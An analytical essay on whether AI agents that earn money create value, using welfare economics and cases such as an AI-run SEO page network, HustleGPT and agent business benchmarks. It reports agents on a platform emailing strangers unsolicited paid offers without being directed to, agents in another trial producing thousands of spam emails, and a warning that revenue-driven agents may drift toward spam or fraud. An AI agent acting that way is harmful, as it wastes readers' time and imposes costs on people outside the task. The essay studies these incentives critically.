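# What counts as value creation when AI agents are paid: profit, benefit and the case of AI-generated SEO spam

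## How the question arises when AI agents are paid

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a browser, an email account or a bank account. Since 2023, people have given AI systems small sums of money and told them to make more. An agent can do this by selling something the buyer finds useful, but it can also earn money from output that benefits nobody. The usual example is web pages mass-produced to catch search traffic. Whether that counts as creating value matters in practice because people now score agents by their earnings, require them to cover their running costs from those earnings, and write rules about which earnings are acceptable.

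In a hypothetical case, an operator gives an agent $300 and tells it to make money. The agent spends all of it on ten domain names, hosting and computing. It looks up what people ask search engines and publishes 5,000 pages that answer those questions by rewording existing pages, with titles, headings and links designed to rank well. Searchers who click see adverts, and after a month the advertising network pays out $900, leaving the operator $600 better off. A reader who wanted to know how to descale a kettle got roughly the same answer as in the next search result, perhaps a slightly worse one, and the site that first published the answer lost a visitor. This raises the question of whether the agent has created value.

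Real cases are similar but involve less money. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) mentions an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, or about ten cents a post. *I Published 35 SEO Blog Articles as an AI Agent* is by another agent, which writes under the name Joey and had instructions to make $1,000 by the end of April. The agent published 35 search-optimised articles in under 48 hours, mainly to attract buyers for the digital products it was trying to sell for $9 to $49.

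In the invented case, the agent's revenue is $900 and its profit, which is revenue minus its own costs, is $600. Benefit is broader. It is the gain to everyone affected (the operator, the readers, the advertisers and the rival sites) minus every loss and every resource used. Value creation here means an increase in benefit over what would have happened without the activity. If the agent had never published its kettle page, the reader would have clicked on a different one, so the value the page created is only the difference it made, which may be tiny or negative. The operator's $600 does count towards benefit, but someone else paid it, and the operator's accounts don't record what they got in return.

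Search engine optimisation, or SEO, means shaping pages so that they rank higher in search results. It can be unobjectionable, as when a plumber puts the name of the town in a page title. SEO spam is the narrower practice of making pages mainly to rank and earn money, with little or no use to the reader. Calling the kettle pages spam therefore assumes that they are of little or no use to readers. It leaves open whether they were beneficial overall, because the operator gained, an advertiser may have found a customer, and benefits to them count too.

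### How money reaches an agent

An ordinary chatbot stops after answering a question, while an agent works towards a goal by choosing a step, using a tool, and reading the result before choosing the next step, and can repeat this for days. *The Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for blockchain-based payment systems for agents, characterises them by goal-directed behaviour, multi-step reasoning and tool use. It also notes that an agent has no legal standing, so it can't enter a contract or take payment in its own name.

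In practice, a person or company lets the agent use their identity. At Running Unattended, a small business that an AI operates in public, a human opened the accounts and provided a prepaid card, and the agent started with $100. Cryptocurrency can remove the need for this arrangement, because whoever holds the secret key to a wallet controls the money in it, and no bank checks who that is. Qu and colleagues point out that some sellers of computing and of access to language models already accept cryptocurrency, so an agent with a wallet can earn and spend without a bank.

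The income can come from selling something, such as a report, a design or an hour of research. It can come from advertising, where a network places adverts on a page and pays the page's owner for views or clicks. It can also come from referral fees, also called affiliate commissions. In that case the page links to a shop using a code that identifies the page, and the shop pays a percentage if the visitor buys. Advertising and referral income both depend on visitors, and a search engine sends visitors free of charge to pages that rank near the top, so a high ranking is worth money. An agent can write one more page for almost nothing, so a few cents of income can cover the page's cost.

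Readers of an AI-generated SEO spam page pay nothing. The money comes from an advertiser or a shop, and neither has to find the page useful.

### From HustleGPT to agents that must pay their own way

The idea of telling an AI to get rich reached a wide public in March 2023, the day after OpenAI released its model GPT-4. *OpenAI GPT-4 users win followers by sharing how they’re using it* (Mollman, 2023) reports that the designer Jackson Greathouse Fall told the model it was "HustleGPT, an entrepreneurial AI" with $100. Its only goal was to turn that into as much money as possible, as fast as possible, without doing anything illegal or requiring manual labour from Fall. GPT-4 proposed an affiliate site about eco-friendly products, which became Green Gadget Guru, and found a cheap domain name that Fall bought. The Australian Computer Society (ACS) described the plan as filling the site with blog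 posts that linked to merchants such as Amazon. Fall also asked for ways to build search traffic, and Benzinga cites one result, an AI-written, keyword-rich post called "Ten Eco-Friendly Kitchen Gadgets".

A strong model's first idea for making money from $100 was close to the kettle case. GPT-4 was hardly an agent here, since it wrote the instructions and Fall carried them out, and the business did not last. The Hustle's *What happened with HustleGPT* reports that Fall paid $8.16 for the domain and $29 for hosting, was told to spend $40 on adverts, and reported $130 in revenue after a week. If those were the only costs, the profit was about $53. The site never got past its first blog post and had placeholder text elsewhere. Meanwhile, Fall's Twitter following had grown from under 4,000 to over 96,000, and investors had, by Fall's count, put in some $7,800. The Hustle doubted they would have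 invested without the publicity, and people were probably not paying for advice on kitchen gadgets.

A few months later Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind who now runs Microsoft's AI division, proposed testing AI by its ability to make money. The original Turing test, from 1950, judged a machine by whether a person could tell its conversation from a human's. Suleyman (2023), in *My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million*, argued that language models had all but passed it and that one could learn little from the result about their effects on the world. In his replacement, an AI would be told to take $100,000 and make $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. It would have to design products, deal with manufacturers, negotiate contracts and run the marketing, though a human could approve some steps, open the bank account and sign documents.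 Suleyman wanted to find out "what it can do" and thought an AI might pass in as little as two years. Agarwal (2026), in *Can AI take $100,000 & legally turn it into $1 million*, reported that in January 2026 Suleyman still named the test as the next big milestone to watch for, and that its wording now included "legally".

By then developers had moved on to agents that have to earn their keep. The description of Conway Research's *automaton*, open-source software for an agent that runs without a human operator, includes the line "If it cannot pay, it stops existing", alongside a rule, elsewhere in the project, that the agent must create "genuine value". Qu and colleagues give the general condition for such an agent to fund itself. Over some period, such as a week, its expected revenue must at least cover its running costs:

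E[R] ≥ C(inference) + C(tools) + C(cloud) + C(transactions) + C(retries)

Here R is revenue, inference is the cost of running the language model, tools are paid outside services, cloud is rented computing and storage, transactions are payment fees, and retries are the waste from failed attempts. One cited model costs about a dollar an hour to run, according to its maker. That is $168 a week, which the $200 from the blog posts would just have covered. The condition includes only the agent's own costs, not the reader's wasted time or the rival site's lost visitors. An agent that meets it by publishing junk survives as well as one that meets it by designing good posters.

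The largest public trial of the arrangement so far is probably iLands, a platform where users create agents that then look for paid work. The platform's unit of account is the token, and about 1,000 tokens represent a dollar of computing. In a statement reproduced by the journalist Ernie Smith (2026), the founder, Kaixin Tang, called tokens the agents' "metabolism". A new agent starts with 3,000 to 10,000 tokens and the average agent spends about 230 a day, so without income the starting balance lasts about two to six weeks. An agent that runs out enters "Deep Rest", a recoverable shutdown. Tang added that the company was still covering much of the real cost.

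In September 2026 the agents began emailing strangers. Tedium's *The Worst Spam Emails* (2026), also by Smith, describes more than a dozen messages in three days, each offering research for around $25. *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide* (Koebler, 2026) lists offers to fact-check an article for $20, to describe what is visible on street-view maps, and to explain for a fee what an AI agent is. Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University who works on AI consciousness, counted roughly 40 emails in a week. Tang apologised, added an unsubscribe link, and said a review had found "no platform directive or human orchestration" behind the emails. If that is right, a balance that runs down and email that costs almost nothing to send were enough to lead the agents to send spam without being told to.

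It would be unfair to dismiss everything on iLands, which counted 77,508 active agents on 23 October 2026. The platform advertises one agent whose email to a philosopher led to a paid commission and another whose novel a reader paid for, and those buyers were free to refuse. But one of the more common themes in the emails Koebler received was that hardly anybody was buying.

As of December 2026, even the best agents struggle to make an honest profit. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three leading models each started five real businesses, and all fifteen lost money. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, puts the total at 12 sales, $825.91 in revenue and $2,742 in losses, before the cost of computing. The businesses ran for only about three days, though, and Andon Labs thinks the models are getting close to making a profit. In an earlier trial by Bottleneck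 Labs, *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), less scrupulous agents produced thousands of spam emails and no revenue. Low-grade content can be profitable when a person directs the work. Roytburg (2025), in Fortune, profiles a 22-year-old who earns $700,000 a year from AI-generated background videos. The profitable spam network in the opening case is therefore a modest extrapolation, and agents will soon get better at business.

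### Measuring, rewarding and limiting

People who disagree about the kettle pages may simply want a definition of value for different jobs.

One use of an agent's earnings is to measure what it can do. Suleyman's test does this, and so does Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, which has models run a simulated vending machine business for a year and scores them on the final bank balance. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra leads the published table with an average of about $15,500. Anthropic likewise described the small shop that a model ran in its office as a preliminary test of an AI's ability to manage and acquire economic resources. Income from spam counts for this purpose, because an agent that finds a gap in the search results, fills it, collects the money and stays under budget has shown competence, whatever the quality of its pages. An evaluator who excluded that income would underestimate the agent, which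 is a bad mistake if the worry is how someone might misuse it.

Suleyman specified a retail platform, so a network funded by adverts wouldn't pass his test however much it made. Profit is also a noisy measure, even of competence. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra came first in the *Make Me a Million-Bench* ranking without making a sale, because it spent so little that it lost only $89 per business. Claude Fable 5.2 made 11 of the 12 sales and came second.

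A definition can also decide what an agent gets rewarded for, whether the reward is a score in training, a share of the takings or another week of computing. The kettle pages look much worse when the definition is used this way, because an agent has reason to repeat whatever earns the reward, so a scheme that counts spam income as value will encourage more spam. Qu and colleagues think that an agent optimising for steady revenue may drift towards spam or fraud if those pay better, even if somebody deployed it for a harmless purpose. Profit is the right reward for an operator who cares only about the $600, but the wrong one for anybody who set the agent to work in the hope that other people would gain. Platforms and AI developers usually say that they hope for this wider benefit.

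Agents also need limits on what they may do. Fall's prompt and Suleyman's later wording rule out only illegal methods, which does little in this case, since publishing a dull page about kettles is generally legal. Running Unattended sets stricter limits. Its agent has 60 days to reach $10,000 in revenue and may not use spam, fake reviews or deceptive design, or pretend to be human. The site describes a target reached by cheating as "worthless". The businesses in Andon Labs' trial had to avoid cold outreach, give easy refunds and sell something that a customer couldn't get just by asking a chatbot. That last rule is close to the definition of value creation above, because it compares the product with what the customer would have had anyway, and the kettle pages would fail it.

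"Value creation" therefore has to meet different requirements depending on whether it serves as a measure, a reward or a limit. A measure can be crude as long as it is hard to fake. A reward has to work even when an agent is searching for the easiest way to collect it. An agent has to apply a limit before it acts, using what it knows at the time, but an agent about to publish its 5,001st page cannot directly know what its readers would have found instead.

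## Revenue, profit and benefit: what a payment shows

An agent can't see what its readers would have found without it, but it can see whether it was paid. Inferring benefit from payment works fairly well for ordinary shopping, but it is less reliable when the money comes from advertising. Many people would say payment is enough evidence, because anyone who pays voluntarily must have wanted something in return and the agent must have supplied it. Examining these premises separately makes it easier to see why the argument is weaker for advertising.

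### The market argument

Econlib, an online economics library, gives the core of it. Both parties to an exchange take part because each expects to gain, so the mercantilist writers of early modern Europe were wrong to think that every trade has a winner and a loser. Milton and Rose Friedman made the same point in their 1980 book *Free to Choose*, in a passage that Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2012) reproduces: no transaction takes place "unless all parties believe they will benefit from it". Getting from there to the claim that a paid agent has produced a net benefit takes three premises:

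1. A voluntary payment shows that the payer expects to gain.
2. The payer is a good judge of that gain.
3. Nobody else loses.

Suppose an agent sells an honest research report for $25, roughly the price the iLands agents were asking. The buyer would have paid up to $40, an amount called the buyer's willingness to pay. The report cost the agent $5 in computing. The buyer's surplus is willingness to pay minus price, or $15, and the agent's surplus is price minus cost, or $20. Together they gain $35. This total would be the same at any price between $5 and $40, because each extra dollar on the price moves a dollar from the buyer to the agent. Money that moves this way without adding to the total is a transfer. So even in a sale where all three premises hold, the $25 of revenue determines only how the buyer and the agent divide the benefit, not how large it is.

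The agent may also have created less than $35, since the buyer might have found a similar report elsewhere. Suppose a freelancer would have sold them an equally good one for $25, using time worth $22. Then the buyer is no better off than without the agent, the agent gains $20, and the freelancer loses a $3 profit. The value created is $17, which is the saving from producing the report for $5 instead of $22. If the freelancer could also have produced it for $5, the value created would be zero.

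A willing buyer can end up worse off than before. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (2026) models a platform that sells both human creators' work and AI-generated content, and charges consumers the most they are willing to pay for the AI content. If the platform has to pay creators for training data, it charges more for the human work. Some consumers who used to get a surplus from that work then switch to the AI content, which leaves them with none. Nobody forces or tricks them into switching, and they have no better option at the new prices. In the model, the gains in total surplus from this switching exceed the losses, so the change can count as value creation even though the buyers get none of it.

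Now suppose the report is a fraud, with invented sources, and is worth nothing. The buyer still paid willingly and expected to gain, but the assumption that the buyer can judge the report has failed. The buyer loses $25 and the agent makes $24 after spending $1 on computing, so together they are $1 worse off before anybody acts on the report. The agent's revenue is the same as in the honest sale, and its profit is $4 higher.

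Buyers can misjudge a purchase even when no one defrauds them. Cost-benefit analysis usually treats willingness to pay as evidence of what people prefer, and the satisfaction of their preferences as a measure of how well off they are. Hausman and McPherson (2009) point out in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics* that false beliefs can lead people to prefer what is worse for them, and that preferences are not always self-interested. Someone who pays a struggling agent $25 for a report out of pity prefers to pay, but the payment is poor evidence of how much the report benefited them.

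Preferences can still be useful evidence. Hausman (2012), in *Why Satisfy Preferences?*, argues that in some circumstances they are good evidence of what will benefit people, and that in others there is little reason to satisfy them. The first kind presumably includes cases where buyers can inspect the goods or have bought them before. Econlib relies on previous purchases in arguing that a buyer will repeat or refuse an exchange depending on whether the last one turned out as expected. A customer's second order is therefore much better evidence than the first, and an agent that sells only once to each customer never gets that evidence. Repeat orders can also mislead if the seller has learned to create the wants it satisfies.

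On an ad-funded page, the advertiser pays money and expects to gain. It is often a decent judge of whether it does, since a business can compare what it spends on adverts with what it sells. The reader spends time but isn't a party to the payment, so whatever the reader gains or loses is an externality, a cost or gain that falls on people outside the transaction. Any gain or loss to the owner of the site the reader would otherwise have visited is also an externality. The payment is good evidence that the advertiser wanted to reach the reader, but it doesn't show whether the page did the reader any good.

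A reader's click is weak evidence that the page benefits them, even though, as a defender of the market argument could point out, the click is a voluntary trade. The reader has seen only a title and a line or two of text, and the page is free, so the click shows only that they hoped it would be worth a few seconds. By the time they can judge the page, the advert has loaded and the reader has already given it those seconds. Experience also corrects mistakes less well than it does in a shop, because the reader returns to the search engine next time and may not remember which site was bad.

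### Two networks with the same profit

Two hypothetical networks of pages illustrate how much the missing information can matter. Each gets a million visits a month, earns $5,000 from advertising and costs $1,000 to run, leaving a profit of $4,000.

In case A, the pages displace better ones in the search results. The owners of the better pages lose the $5,000, and each reader takes 20 seconds longer to find the answer. A million such delays total about 5,556 hours, which costs readers $83,333 at $15 an hour. Advertisers are unaffected because they spend the same amount to reach the same people.

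In case B, the pages answer questions that nobody had answered. They displace no one and save each reader 20 seconds. Advertisers spend $5,000 that they wouldn't otherwise have spent and get $5,000 of extra profit back, so they break even.

The net benefit in each case is:

net benefit = (revenue − costs) − losses to displaced owners + net gain to advertisers + (visits × seconds saved per visit × value of a second)

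| Change over one month | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Network's revenue | +$5,000 | +$5,000 |
| Network's costs | −$1,000 | −$1,000 |
| Owners of displaced pages | −$5,000 | $0 |
| Advertisers | $0 | $0 |
| Readers | −$83,333 | +$83,333 |
| **Net benefit** | **−$84,333** | **+$87,333** |

Someone who saw only their accounts could not tell the two networks apart. The readers' row determines the result because each visit earns only half a cent from advertising, the value of 1.2 seconds of a reader's time at $15 an hour. If a page saves or wastes more than 1.2 seconds per visit, its effect on readers is larger than its revenue.

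One could object to valuing readers' time at $15 an hour, but case A comes out negative even if their time is worth nothing. The $5,000 is then a pure transfer from the old owners to the new one, and the network has used up $1,000 of resources to make it happen. Case A would break even if readers gained $1,000 between them, which is a tenth of a cent each, or about 0.24 seconds at $15 an hour. This is a very low bar, which favours the newcomer. On these figures, a page that displaces another creates value if it gets readers to the answer half a second sooner.

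The table can fairly include the old owners' $5,000 loss because the same $5,000 also appears as the network's revenue, so the two entries cancel. Every good new bakery also takes trade from an old one, but its customers get better or cheaper bread. That gain makes up for the bakery's costs and would appear in the customers' row. The table leaves out later effects, such as the owners of the better pages giving up and taking them down.

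A real network would probably mix the two kinds of page. If revenue and costs per visit are the same for both, the network's net benefit is zero when about 49% of visits go to case B pages. Its profit is $4,000 whether that share is 10% or 90%.

These calculations measure gains and losses in dollars, an awkward unit for benefit because willingness to pay depends on income as well as need. A tenant with $50 left until payday might offer $2 for a clear answer about recovering a deposit, while a rich person offers $200 for help choosing a sofa. Measured by willingness to pay, the sofa advice is worth a hundred times more, though the tenant may well need the answer more. The example avoided this problem by valuing everyone's time at $15 an hour. If case A's readers were poor and would pay only $3 to save an hour, their measured loss would shrink to $16,667, even though they would waste just as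 much time. Dollar sums are still useful for comparison with profit, but they can understate harm to people without much money.

### Creating value and capturing it

Case B's network produced $87,333 of benefit and kept $4,000. Case A's network also kept $4,000, but by diverting money that would have gone to someone else. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) distinguishes value creation from value capture and treats price and profit as partial signals of value creation. Capturing value means ending up with it, regardless of who produced it, and most businesses both create and capture value.

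Economists studied the difference between profit and benefit long before AI agents existed. Baumol (1990), in *Entrepreneurship*, defined entrepreneurs as people who are ingenious and creative in finding ways to add to their own wealth, power and prestige, which does not require them to be useful. Their efforts can be productive, as when they introduce a better product; unproductive, as when they discover a legal manoeuvre that diverts money to whoever uses it first; or destructive, leaving the economy worse off. Baumol hypothesised that every society has enterprising people, and that what they do with their talents depends heavily on the "rules of the game", meaning which activities the society rewards.

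Baumol's evidence is historical. In ancient Rome a man of rank could respectably get rich from land, moneylending or political office, but not from industry or trade. Cicero, an honest governor by the standards of the day, came home from his province with 2.2 million sesterces, more than three times what he once described as a luxurious annual income. The Romans had the water mill by the first century BC, but it didn't come into general use until the fifth and sixth centuries AD. By the early fourteenth century there were 68 mills along less than a mile of the Seine in Paris, and Baumol thought it plausible that better rewards for industry contributed to this. The argument rests on a few episodes and secondary sources, and Baumol conceded that it was not conclusive and that historians dispute many of the details. It is probably best read as a good explanation of how clever people can work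 hard for centuries without making others much richer.

An agent whose only instruction is to make money is an entrepreneur in this sense. Baumol took people's goals as given because he thought policymakers could change rewards much faster than they could change people's characters. On that view, whether such an agent chooses posters or kettle pages depends mostly on which pays better.

Rent-seeking is a form of capture in which people spend resources to obtain a transfer, typically through a government privilege. The name is unfortunate because seeking rent can be harmless. Econlib's entry on the subject defines "rent" as any payment beyond what is needed to keep a worker or resource in its present use. Someone who earns $150,000 and would stay in the job for $130,000 collects $20,000 in rent, and there is nothing wrong with asking for a raise, since the employer can refuse. The harm comes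 from using up real resources to win privileges at other people's expense.

Gordon Tullock, the economist who first set out the problem, argued that the social cost of a monopoly includes the resources spent to win it. Economists had counted only the purchases that customers gave up because of the monopolist's high prices. They left out the extra money that the remaining customers paid, because it was a transfer. Two studies that measured the loss this way put it at 0.07% and 0.01% of American national product. Tullock (2003), in *The Origin Rent-Seeking Concept*, recalls the objection he published in 1967. If a firm can win a monopoly profit of $100 by spending $99 to drive out its rivals, it will spend the $99. Its accounts then show a profit of $1, which makes the monopoly look trivial, although customers are paying the full $100 and the firm has spent $99 to get it. Similarly, the money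 a thief steals is a transfer, but the thief's efforts and the victim's locks use resources. Tollison (2012), in *The economic theory of rent seeking*, describes rent seeking as the conversion of transfers into social costs when people spend real resources to capture them.

Anne Krueger's 1974 paper *The Political Economy of the Rent-Seeking Society* introduced the term "rent-seeking" and examined countries that limited imports by licence. Krueger argued that the form of the waste depends on how officials hand out the licences. If they give more to firms with bigger factories, firms build capacity they don't need. If every applicant gets a share, too many small wholesalers set up in business. If officials use their own judgement, firms spend money on trips to the capital, bribes and jobs for officials' relatives. Krueger estimated that rents of all kinds equalled 7.3% of India's national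 income in 1964, and that rents from import licences alone equalled about 15% of Turkey's national product in 1968.

In Krueger's model, people leave farming to chase licences until chasing them pays no better than the farm wage. Suppose the licences are worth $1 million a year, beyond the ordinary cost of distributing the goods, and a farm worker earns $1,000. About a thousand people end up chasing licences, and the country gives up as much as $1 million worth of food while importing nothing extra. With full competition, the value of the licences therefore roughly measures the waste. Competition in India and Turkey may not have been that complete. According to Econlib, Krueger did not estimate what share of the rents people used up in pursuing them, and Tullock later suspected that spending on rent-seeking in democracies was not very large.

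Case A has the same structure, but without a government. The $5,000 of advertising income is the prize, and the network spends $1,000 to take it from the previous owners. If four more networks each spend $1,000 competing for the same visitors, the total cost equals the prize, and the networks break even on average. Contests for search rankings can work like this. Cheaper writing doesn't necessarily reduce the waste, because it also draws in more networks. Lasso de la Vega, Volij and Weinschelbaum quote John Stuart Mill's complaint about how much of the world's effort and talent goes into "merely neutralizing one another".

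### Middlemen, arbitrage and advertising

If capturing money from others is suspect, a lot of respectable work may look suspect too. A wholesaler manufactures nothing, an arbitrageur profits from price differences between markets, and an advertiser often just wants its rival's customers. People have accused traders of being parasites for centuries, mostly wrongly.

The economics of rent-seeking doesn't support the accusation. In Krueger's model, distribution is productive because it takes labour to bring each unit of imports to the customer, and the people who do this work earn their pay. The waste is the labour that goes into getting import licences. Arbitrage can be productive as well. Suppose a trader buys a spare generator for $400 from an owner who values it at $350, spends $50 on transport, and sells it for $700 in a town with a power cut, to someone who would have paid $900. The trader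 makes $250, the old owner $50 and the new one $200, so together they gain $500 although nobody has manufactured anything. Another trader might make the same $250 but create almost no value, because someone else was about to drive the generator to the same town and the trader only got to it a minute earlier.

Advertising is similarly mixed. An advert can tell a householder with a burst pipe about a plumber two streets away, which helps both the householder and the plumber. It can also move customers between two nearly identical brands, and Tullock mentions advertising as a good example of an investment in keeping competitors out. The page that carries the advert might earn the same either way. Case B assumed that advertisers' extra profit came at nobody else's expense. If all of it came from rival firms, the net benefit would fall by $5,000, to $82,333. That is still large because most of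 the benefit went to readers.

Baumol's main modern examples of unproductive enterprise in his 1990 article were takeover bids and antitrust lawsuits, but he recognized that a takeover can also remove bad managers and a lawsuit can stop a real abuse. A rule that discourages wasteful takeovers and lawsuits will probably discourage some useful ones too.

A middleman is useful if people would be worse off without them. Kettle pages made by rewording other pages can pass this test. An agent that reads twelve rambling forum threads and publishes one clear answer might save its readers a good deal of time. An agent that rewords the top search result and then outranks it is closer to the trader who got there a minute early, because readers would probably have found the same information without it.

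We can't tell these agents apart by the payment, but it still matters what the payment rewards. Baumol discusses the land that English monarchs granted to favourites. A new owner sometimes farmed the land better than the old one, but the way monarchs granted it did not make this likely. An ordinary sale is somewhat more likely to bring a benefit, since the buyer has to value the thing at more than its price. Advertising income from a web page falls between the two, because it goes to whoever attracts visitors, and being useful is one way to attract them.

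### Large benefits with little revenue

Profit can also greatly understate benefit. Nordhaus (2005), in *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy*, estimated that American firms' profits from their own innovations were a "miniscule fraction" of what those innovations were worth to society. When rivals copy a good idea, competition lowers prices, and customers end up with most of the gain.

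This partly supports the market argument, because it means that a successful inventor's profit usually understates the benefit. But the estimate covers innovation across a whole economy, so it gives no reason to multiply a particular website's profits by some large number. Case A's network produced no innovation, so its profit does not understate its benefit in this way.

Digital goods make the gap especially wide. As Ruan points out, a plentiful digital product can sell for almost nothing and still benefit people enormously. Suppose an agent spends $100 on computing to find the cause of a common software fault, then posts the fix for free. Ten thousand programmers each save half an hour, which at $40 an hour is worth $200,000 to them. A few of them donate a total of $60. The agent has created $199,900 of value and lost $40. If it has to pay its own running costs, it will eventually run out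 of money, while the network in case A keeps making a profit of $4,000 a month.

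## Low quality and no value: where they differ

Payment is poor evidence that a web page helped its readers, so people often judge automated pages by their quality instead. But "low quality" can mean at least four things: that a page is cheap to make, badly written, false, or useless to its readers.

Only uselessness bears directly on whether a page creates value. Being cheap to produce is by itself an advantage, because a cheap page uses fewer resources. Bad writing wastes readers' time, but a clumsy answer can still be worth having when there is no other. False statements mostly harm the people who rely on them. A page can also be expensive, well written and accurate but still useless to its visitors. For example, a scholarly history of the kettle doesn't help someone who searched for how to remove limescale.

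### How "slop" came to mix these senses

The usual word for low-quality AI output is now "slop". *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (Li and Banks, 2026) traces the word to about 1400 and to Old English words for dung and slime. It later meant animal feed and refuse. In the 2010s, users of anonymous forums such as 4chan applied it to films and other entertainment they thought lazy and all the same. After text-to-image models came out, people began using it for AI-generated pictures.

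Willison, a software developer, suggested a narrower use of "slop" in *Slop is the new name for unwanted AI-generated content* (May 2024). Willison agreed with a social media post that the word was becoming to AI content what "spam" is to email, and reserved it for content "mindlessly generated and thrust upon someone who didn't ask for it". Willison's example was a Microsoft travel guide that recommended the Ottawa Food Bank to tourists. On this definition slop depends on the publisher's carelessness and the recipient's lack of consent, so an accurate page could qualify. It isn't clear whether the kettle pages would, since the searcher did ask a question.

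The dictionaries then made quality the main criterion. Merriam-Webster chose "slop" as its 2025 word of the year and defined it as low-quality digital content produced with AI, usually in quantity (ABC News, *'Slop' crowned Merriam-Webster word of the year*, 2025). That definition doesn't explain what makes content low quality. *Why Slop Matters* (Kommers, Duede and colleagues, 2026) argues that slop has no sharp boundary and lists three features that most of it shares: surface competence with little substance underneath, far less effort than the same work would take without AI, and suitability for mass production. The last two describe how people make the content. The first is nearly the opposite of bad writing, since a typical AI-written office memo has excellent grammar.

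*Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues, 2025) asked 19 people with backgrounds in writing, journalism, linguistics, philosophy and language technology what makes a text slop. Their answers fell into three groups, roughly useless, false and badly written. Professional copy-editors then marked faults in news articles and in short answers to search queries. Pairs of editors often highlighted the same passages, but they hardly agreed on which texts were slop overall. Agreement ranged from −0.12 to 0.11 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, although this measure tends to be low when few texts get the label.

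Irrelevance was the strongest predictor of an editor calling a text slop. Which faults mattered also varied with the text's purpose. Factual errors and poor structure mattered most in the short answers, while tone, coherence and lack of substance mattered more in the news. This seems right, because someone looking up a boiling point can tolerate clumsy prose if the number is correct.

Ordinary users mix these senses even more freely. Li and Banks read 516 Reddit posts and comments about slop and found complaints about distorted bodies, nonsensical plots, falsehoods, cruelty to animals and platforms that push slop on people. They also found people who enjoyed it. One AI-generated video about a ginger cat whose partner leaves him for a rich white cat had 186.5 million views. In book reviews, calling a book AI-generated can be a complaint about its usefulness. Dibia (2026), in *Is This Book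 AI-Generated?*, analysed 863 critical reviews of Amazon bestsellers and found that some reviewers use "AI-generated" to mean shallow or generic. Others give concrete evidence that a machine wrote the book, such as an author who doesn't exist.

### What readers think when they know, and when they don't

Experiments can separate readers' beliefs about how a text was made from how much they like it. In *Know Your Author*, Todasco and Cesare (2026) gave 254 people one of two very short stories, both written by the AI model Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Some readers saw a human author's name, some saw Claude's and some saw no author. Average ratings out of seven were 4.72 with the human label, 4.52 with the AI label and 4.37 with none, differences small enough to be due to chance. But readers thought the story had taken about 148 minutes to write when it had the human label and about 6 minutes when it had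 the AI label.

Readers in the study who believed a story was cheap to make liked it about as much as readers who didn't. This is decent evidence against treating cheapness as a defect in itself, at least for light fiction. But the study was too small to rule out a modest penalty, and the penalty may be larger where trust matters. Dibia cites work covering 13 experiments and more than 3,000 people, in which disclosing the use of AI reduced trust. This loss of trust could be reasonable, since a reader who can't check a page's facts may want to know whether anyone else did.

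How good a piece of writing seems depends a lot on who is reading it. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025), AI models and writers from leading creative writing programmes imitated famous authors in excerpts of up to 450 words. Readers then chose between pairs of excerpts without knowing who had written which. When the models were given only instructions and examples, 28 readers with creative writing training strongly preferred the human excerpts for quality (an odds ratio of 0.13 for the AI, where 1 means no preference), while 516 college-educated general readers leaned towards the AI (1.82). Both groups preferred the AI excerpts when a model had been further trained on an author's complete works. The models dated from 2024, and newer ones would probably do better.

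An expert's contempt for a page is therefore weak evidence that its actual readers are worse off, and liking a text is also weak evidence of its worth. In *Artificial Aesthetics*, Karim (2026) asked 117 people to rate answers from four AI models and bid real money for access. Participants had consistent tastes in style, but how attractive they found the answers was not significantly linked to how much they bid.

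### Six hard cases

To judge the value of work and not just its quality, we have to ask who gains, who loses and what would have happened otherwise. The numbers in these cases are invented.

Automated weather pages are formulaic, but they can still create value. Suppose a program publishes a daily forecast for a hamlet high above the nearest town, and the public forecast is usually wrong about snow there. Fifty people read the program's forecast and each would pay two cents for it, so it is worth a dollar a day to them. A human forecaster would cost $20 a day, so nobody would hire one, but the program costs a cent a day. Compared with having no local forecast, it creates 99 cents of value a day. Kommers and colleagues make this argument for slop in general, saying that most of what people would like to read or watch has too small an audience to justify making it by hand. The argument fails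 if the national weather service already has a good page for the hamlet. Then readers gain almost nothing from the automated page, and they are worse off if it is less accurate and ranks higher.

Rough machine translation is harder to judge. A leaflet on crop disease, even in broken sentences, could save the harvest of a farmer who reads only a language with few written texts and would otherwise have no leaflet. A farmer who also reads Spanish would do better with the Spanish original, and anybody who follows a mistranslated pesticide dose may lose the crop. Bad translations can also harm people who never read them. A thousand clumsy pages make little difference among billions in English, but in a small language they might be a large share of everything online, and learners and translation software would pick up the mistakes. A few leaflets that people need, labelled as machine translations,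 probably create value, but ten thousand unlabelled encyclopaedia articles could easily destroy it.

Romance readers pay partly for the formula. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026) notes that readers of genre fiction come back for the same tropes. But they already have plenty of novels to choose from, so an AI novel's value should be measured against the book they would otherwise have read. *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products* (Reimers and Waldfogel, 2026) found that monthly book releases tripled between 2022 and late 2025 while average ratings and usage fell. The number of modestly used books still rose, and the paper estimates that AI books modestly increased consumer surplus. Other writers lose sales, though part of that loss is a transfer to others. Readers who care that a person wrote the book also lose if nobody tells them AI wrote it.

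A horoscope is false as a prediction, but many readers don't treat it as one. Someone who reads one aloud at breakfast for a laugh gets a small pleasure they would otherwise have got from the crossword, while a reader who turns down a good job because of the same horoscope may lose a great deal. If an AI replaces the columnist and no reader can tell, readers are as well off as before, and the newspaper keeps the fee it used to pay the columnist. The value created is then what the columnist's time is worth in other work, minus the cost of computing.

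The most harmful of the six is a fluent page with false medical advice. Suppose 10,000 parents read a page that gives the wrong dose of a children's medicine, and it saves each of them 20 seconds of searching. At $15 an hour, the time saved is worth $833. A single $10,000 hospital stay would cost twelve times as much. The good writing makes the harm worse, because clumsy prose might have put some parents off. The page is also worse than no page, since without it they might have read the packet or rung a pharmacist.

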